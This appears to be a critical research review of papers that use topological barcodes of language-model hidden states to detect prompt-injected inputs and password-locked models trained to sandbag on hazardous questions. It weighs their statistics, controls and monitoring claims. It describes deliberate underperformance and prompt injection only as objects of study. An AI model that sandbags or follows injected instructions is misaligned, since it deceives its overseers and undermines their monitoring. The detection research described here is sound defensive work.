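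We estimate that even the weakest linear method in the paper's comparison would be almost perfectly accurate if it classified groups of inputs. That method, a logistic regression on hidden states reduced to 128 dimensions, had an accuracy of 0.6225. If it were equally accurate on both classes and its predictions for 4,096 independent inputs were combined by majority vote, about 2,550 predictions would be correct on average, with a standard deviation of 31. The majority would be wrong only if fewer than 2,048 were correct, which is 16 standard deviations below the average.

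The subsamples also overlap. There were 64 from each class. If half of the 62,000 examples were clean, any two clean subsamples would share about 540 examples. After a 70/30 split, about 99.8% of the examples in a clean test subsample would also appear in at least one training subsample. The test therefore provides little evidence about new inputs, even though no subsample is in both the training and test sets.

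An appendix experiment that varied the number and size of the subsamples largely answers this objection for the later layers of Mistral. At layers 16 and 32, classification remained perfect with as few as 30 subsamples of 100 inputs from each class. If these came from the full test set, only about 7% of the examples in a test subsample would also appear in the training subsamples, so reuse can't explain the result. Layer 1 required at least 500 subsamples. Even at 100 inputs each, that is at least 50,000 draws per class, so if each class has about 31,000 examples, the same ones must have appeared repeatedly.

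The result is therefore good evidence that clean and manipulated inputs form differently shaped populations in Mistral's later layers, but it doesn't show that a barcode can detect a single manipulated prompt. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026) describes the work as a detection framework. However, Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods already separate single inputs well, and they present their barcodes mainly as a way to interpret the difference.

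A monitor would also receive groups that mix normal and manipulated inputs, instead of pure groups. If 1% of a company's inputs were manipulated, a group of 4,096 would contain about 41 of them, and the other 4,055 would largely determine the barcode. The experiments give no accuracy for this case. Computing each barcode of 4,096 points took about 37 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, whereas a linear classifier needs only one dot product per input.

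### Controls in the appendices

The appendices contain other controls, but they mostly concern different measures. One is the local dispersion ratio. For each input, the researchers take the change in the final token's hidden state caused by reading the document, find its 30 nearest neighbours among the other inputs' changes, and compare the variance in the main direction with the variance in all the others:

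LDR = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁,

where λ₁ is the variance in the direction of greatest variance, λ₂ that in the next, and so on. A high value means that the neighbours spread out in many directions. In the middle layers, inputs whose hidden instruction the model followed or ignored had higher ratios than clean inputs, while those it refused had lower ones. This relates the geometry to behaviour, but it uses ordinary variance and not topology.

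The researchers checked the ratio by comparing clean inputs with other clean inputs and manipulated inputs with other manipulated inputs. The differences were close to zero, as expected. They also mixed the two kinds and split the mixture at random, which should have given the same result. Instead they found systematic differences resembling those between clean and manipulated inputs, which they interpret as support for the measure. I think this is a warning sign, because two random halves of the same mixture have the same expected geometry. Either the split was not random or the ratio is less stable than the other checks suggest.

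Another test used attacks from a public competition, some of them designed to evade a defence based on hidden states. At layer 16 of Mistral, the barcode had 12 loops for clean inputs and 4 for attacks, and the median birth of the loops rose from 69 to 85. This is consistent with topological compression. But the barcode also had 64 H0 bars for clean inputs and 50 for attacks, which suggests that the attack cloud had fewer points, and a smaller cloud tends to have fewer loops that are born later.

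In the same test, the mean H0 death fell from 55.4 to 51.7, the opposite of the main result. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack inputs that lay very close together, and they note that the median rose. They may be right, but the test compares only one barcode of each kind. Repeating the test with equal-sized subsamples would show whether the differences exceed ordinary variation.

### Models that underperform without a password

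The second manipulation trains models to sandbag, which means to deliberately perform below their ability. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions about hazardous subjects correctly when the prompt contained a password and incorrectly when it did not. They then compared the models' hidden states without the password (the locked state) and with it (the elicited state).

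The classifier was again perfect, but the shape changed differently. The table gives Mistral's values in the manipulated condition minus those in the normal one.

| Layer | Prompt injection: mean birth of loops | Prompt injection: number of loops | Locked state: mean birth of loops | Locked state: number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | −4 | +0.005 | −27 |
| 8 | +0.03 | −119 | +0.19 | −14 |
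| 16 | +0.24 | −155 | −0.04 | −11 |
| 24 | +0.57 | −154 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | +14.7 | −166 | −14.6 | −9 |

Under prompt injection, Mistral's loops form at larger scales from layer 8 onwards. In the locked state, they form at larger scales in the first two of these layers but at smaller scales in the last three. At the last layer, these opposite shifts are almost equal in size. Loops are also shorter-lived in the locked state at layers 24 and 32, but longer-lived under prompt injection.

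Llama 3 8B fits the original pattern better. Its loops are fewer in the locked state and form later at all five layers. But the results for Mistral contradict the claim that both kinds of manipulation leave the same topological signature across models and layers. Perfect accuracy doesn't show that the signature is shared, because a separate classifier for each condition can learn a difference in either direction. A direct test would be to train a classifier on prompt injection and test it on locked models.

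The appendix on subsample size doesn't cover these models, and overlap is a greater concern for them. The researchers recorded hidden states on a held-out part of a set of only 3,347 questions, so they could not have drawn 4,096 different questions for a subsample. They must have used smaller subsamples, several versions of each question or repeated points, and each of these affects how we should interpret the barcodes.

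The two sets of prompts also differ in the password itself, which could change the hidden states whether or not the model had learned to underperform. Running the same prompts through the original models, with and without the password, would show how much of the change comes from the extra words.

### Barcodes for a single prompt

Fay and colleagues also describe a method that computes a barcode for each input. They take the hidden states of one token at two layers and plot each neuron, meaning each position in the hidden state, as a point in a plane. The neuron's value at the first layer is the horizontal coordinate, and its value at the second is the vertical coordinate. A model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states gives 4,096 points.

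If a layer changed nothing, all the points would lie on the diagonal and form no loops. Changes scatter the points, which can create loops. Fay and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 clean and 1,000 manipulated inputs and measured total H1 persistence. In Mistral, clean inputs had higher values in early layers and manipulated inputs had higher values in later ones, with the order switching at around layer 12. The order switched at about layer 15 or later in Llama 3 8B, while in Phi-3-mini clean inputs had higher values throughout.

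As a control, the researchers shuffled the neurons, which broke the match between the two layers. The difference between clean and manipulated inputs disappeared, so the result depends on how individual neurons change, not just on how large their values are. The method therefore also depends on the model's coordinates. Rotating the hidden states at both layers would preserve all distances between prompts but could completely change the cloud of neurons.

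The researchers found that layers with high variance in these barcode numbers also tended to have a large difference between clean and manipulated inputs. For total H1 persistence, the rank correlation between the two was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.93 in Llama and 0.50 in Phi-3-mini. They suggest that a monitor could use the variance to choose layers without knowing which inputs are manipulated.

Part of this correlation, however, follows from arithmetic. If half the inputs are clean and half manipulated, and their averages differ by d, the variance of the combined set includes a term d²/4, so a larger difference increases the variance. If only 1% of the inputs were manipulated, that term would be about 0.01d², 25 times smaller, and ordinary variation could easily hide it.

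The reported results compare averages over 1,000 inputs, so they don't establish how accurately a single input could be classified. Testing that would only require training a classifier on the existing barcodes.

*TIPS* (2026) treats the hidden states of a single prompt's tokens as the cloud. It computes seven numbers from the H0 and H1 barcodes at one layer and uses them to classify ill-posed questions. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a simpler method that doesn't use topology, in which a small detector checks hidden states for signs of malicious prompts. In a proof-of-concept test with Llama 3.1 8B, this detector increased refusals of harmful inputs and prompt injections compared with the baselines. A topological detector for single prompts would need to outperform a detector of this kind on the same inputs.

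### A disagreement in smaller models

Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also report topological compression in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, a paper from the student research workshop at the language-technology conference ACL. They studied attention maps in six small models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DistilGPT2. They gave restaurant and business reviews prefixes meant to reduce the models' performance, and added malicious instructions to programming tasks. Each point cloud contains the tokens of one input, and they compared 20 or 50 inputs per condition.

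In the reviews with added prefixes, loops appeared at smaller scales and were shorter-lived, and more of them existed at once at the peak. Fay and colleagues found the opposite under prompt injection, where loops appeared at larger scales, lasted longer and were fewer at the peak. Tsai and colleagues present their results as agreeing with the earlier work, but they define compression partly by shorter-lived loops, so the two papers use "compression" for different changes. The results need not conflict, because a cloud of tokens in an attention map can change differently from a cloud of prompts.

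Text length could explain the change in the reviews. A token's attention weights add up to one, so with n tokens the average weight is 1/n. The paper defines the distance between tokens as 1 minus the attention weight, but its loops form at scales near 0.01, which would require weights near 0.99. These scales make more sense if the program used the rescaled weights themselves as distances. In that case, a longer text would have smaller weights, so its loops would form at smaller scales.

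The number of loops peaked at a scale of about 0.013 without the prefix and 0.011 with it. If the scale is inversely proportional to the number of tokens, adding 15 tokens to an 80-token review would produce this shift, whatever the added words meant. Rescaling complicates the calculation, but the prefix's length is still a plausible cause.

The study also doesn't establish whether the prefixes reduced performance, because its examples of model output are illustrative, not actual, and several of the models, such as BERT, don't normally generate answers or follow instructions. The study included no trained classifier, so it doesn't show how reliably the barcodes identify manipulated inputs. Adding neutral prefixes of the same length to the clean reviews would show whether any of the difference remains when both sets have extra words.
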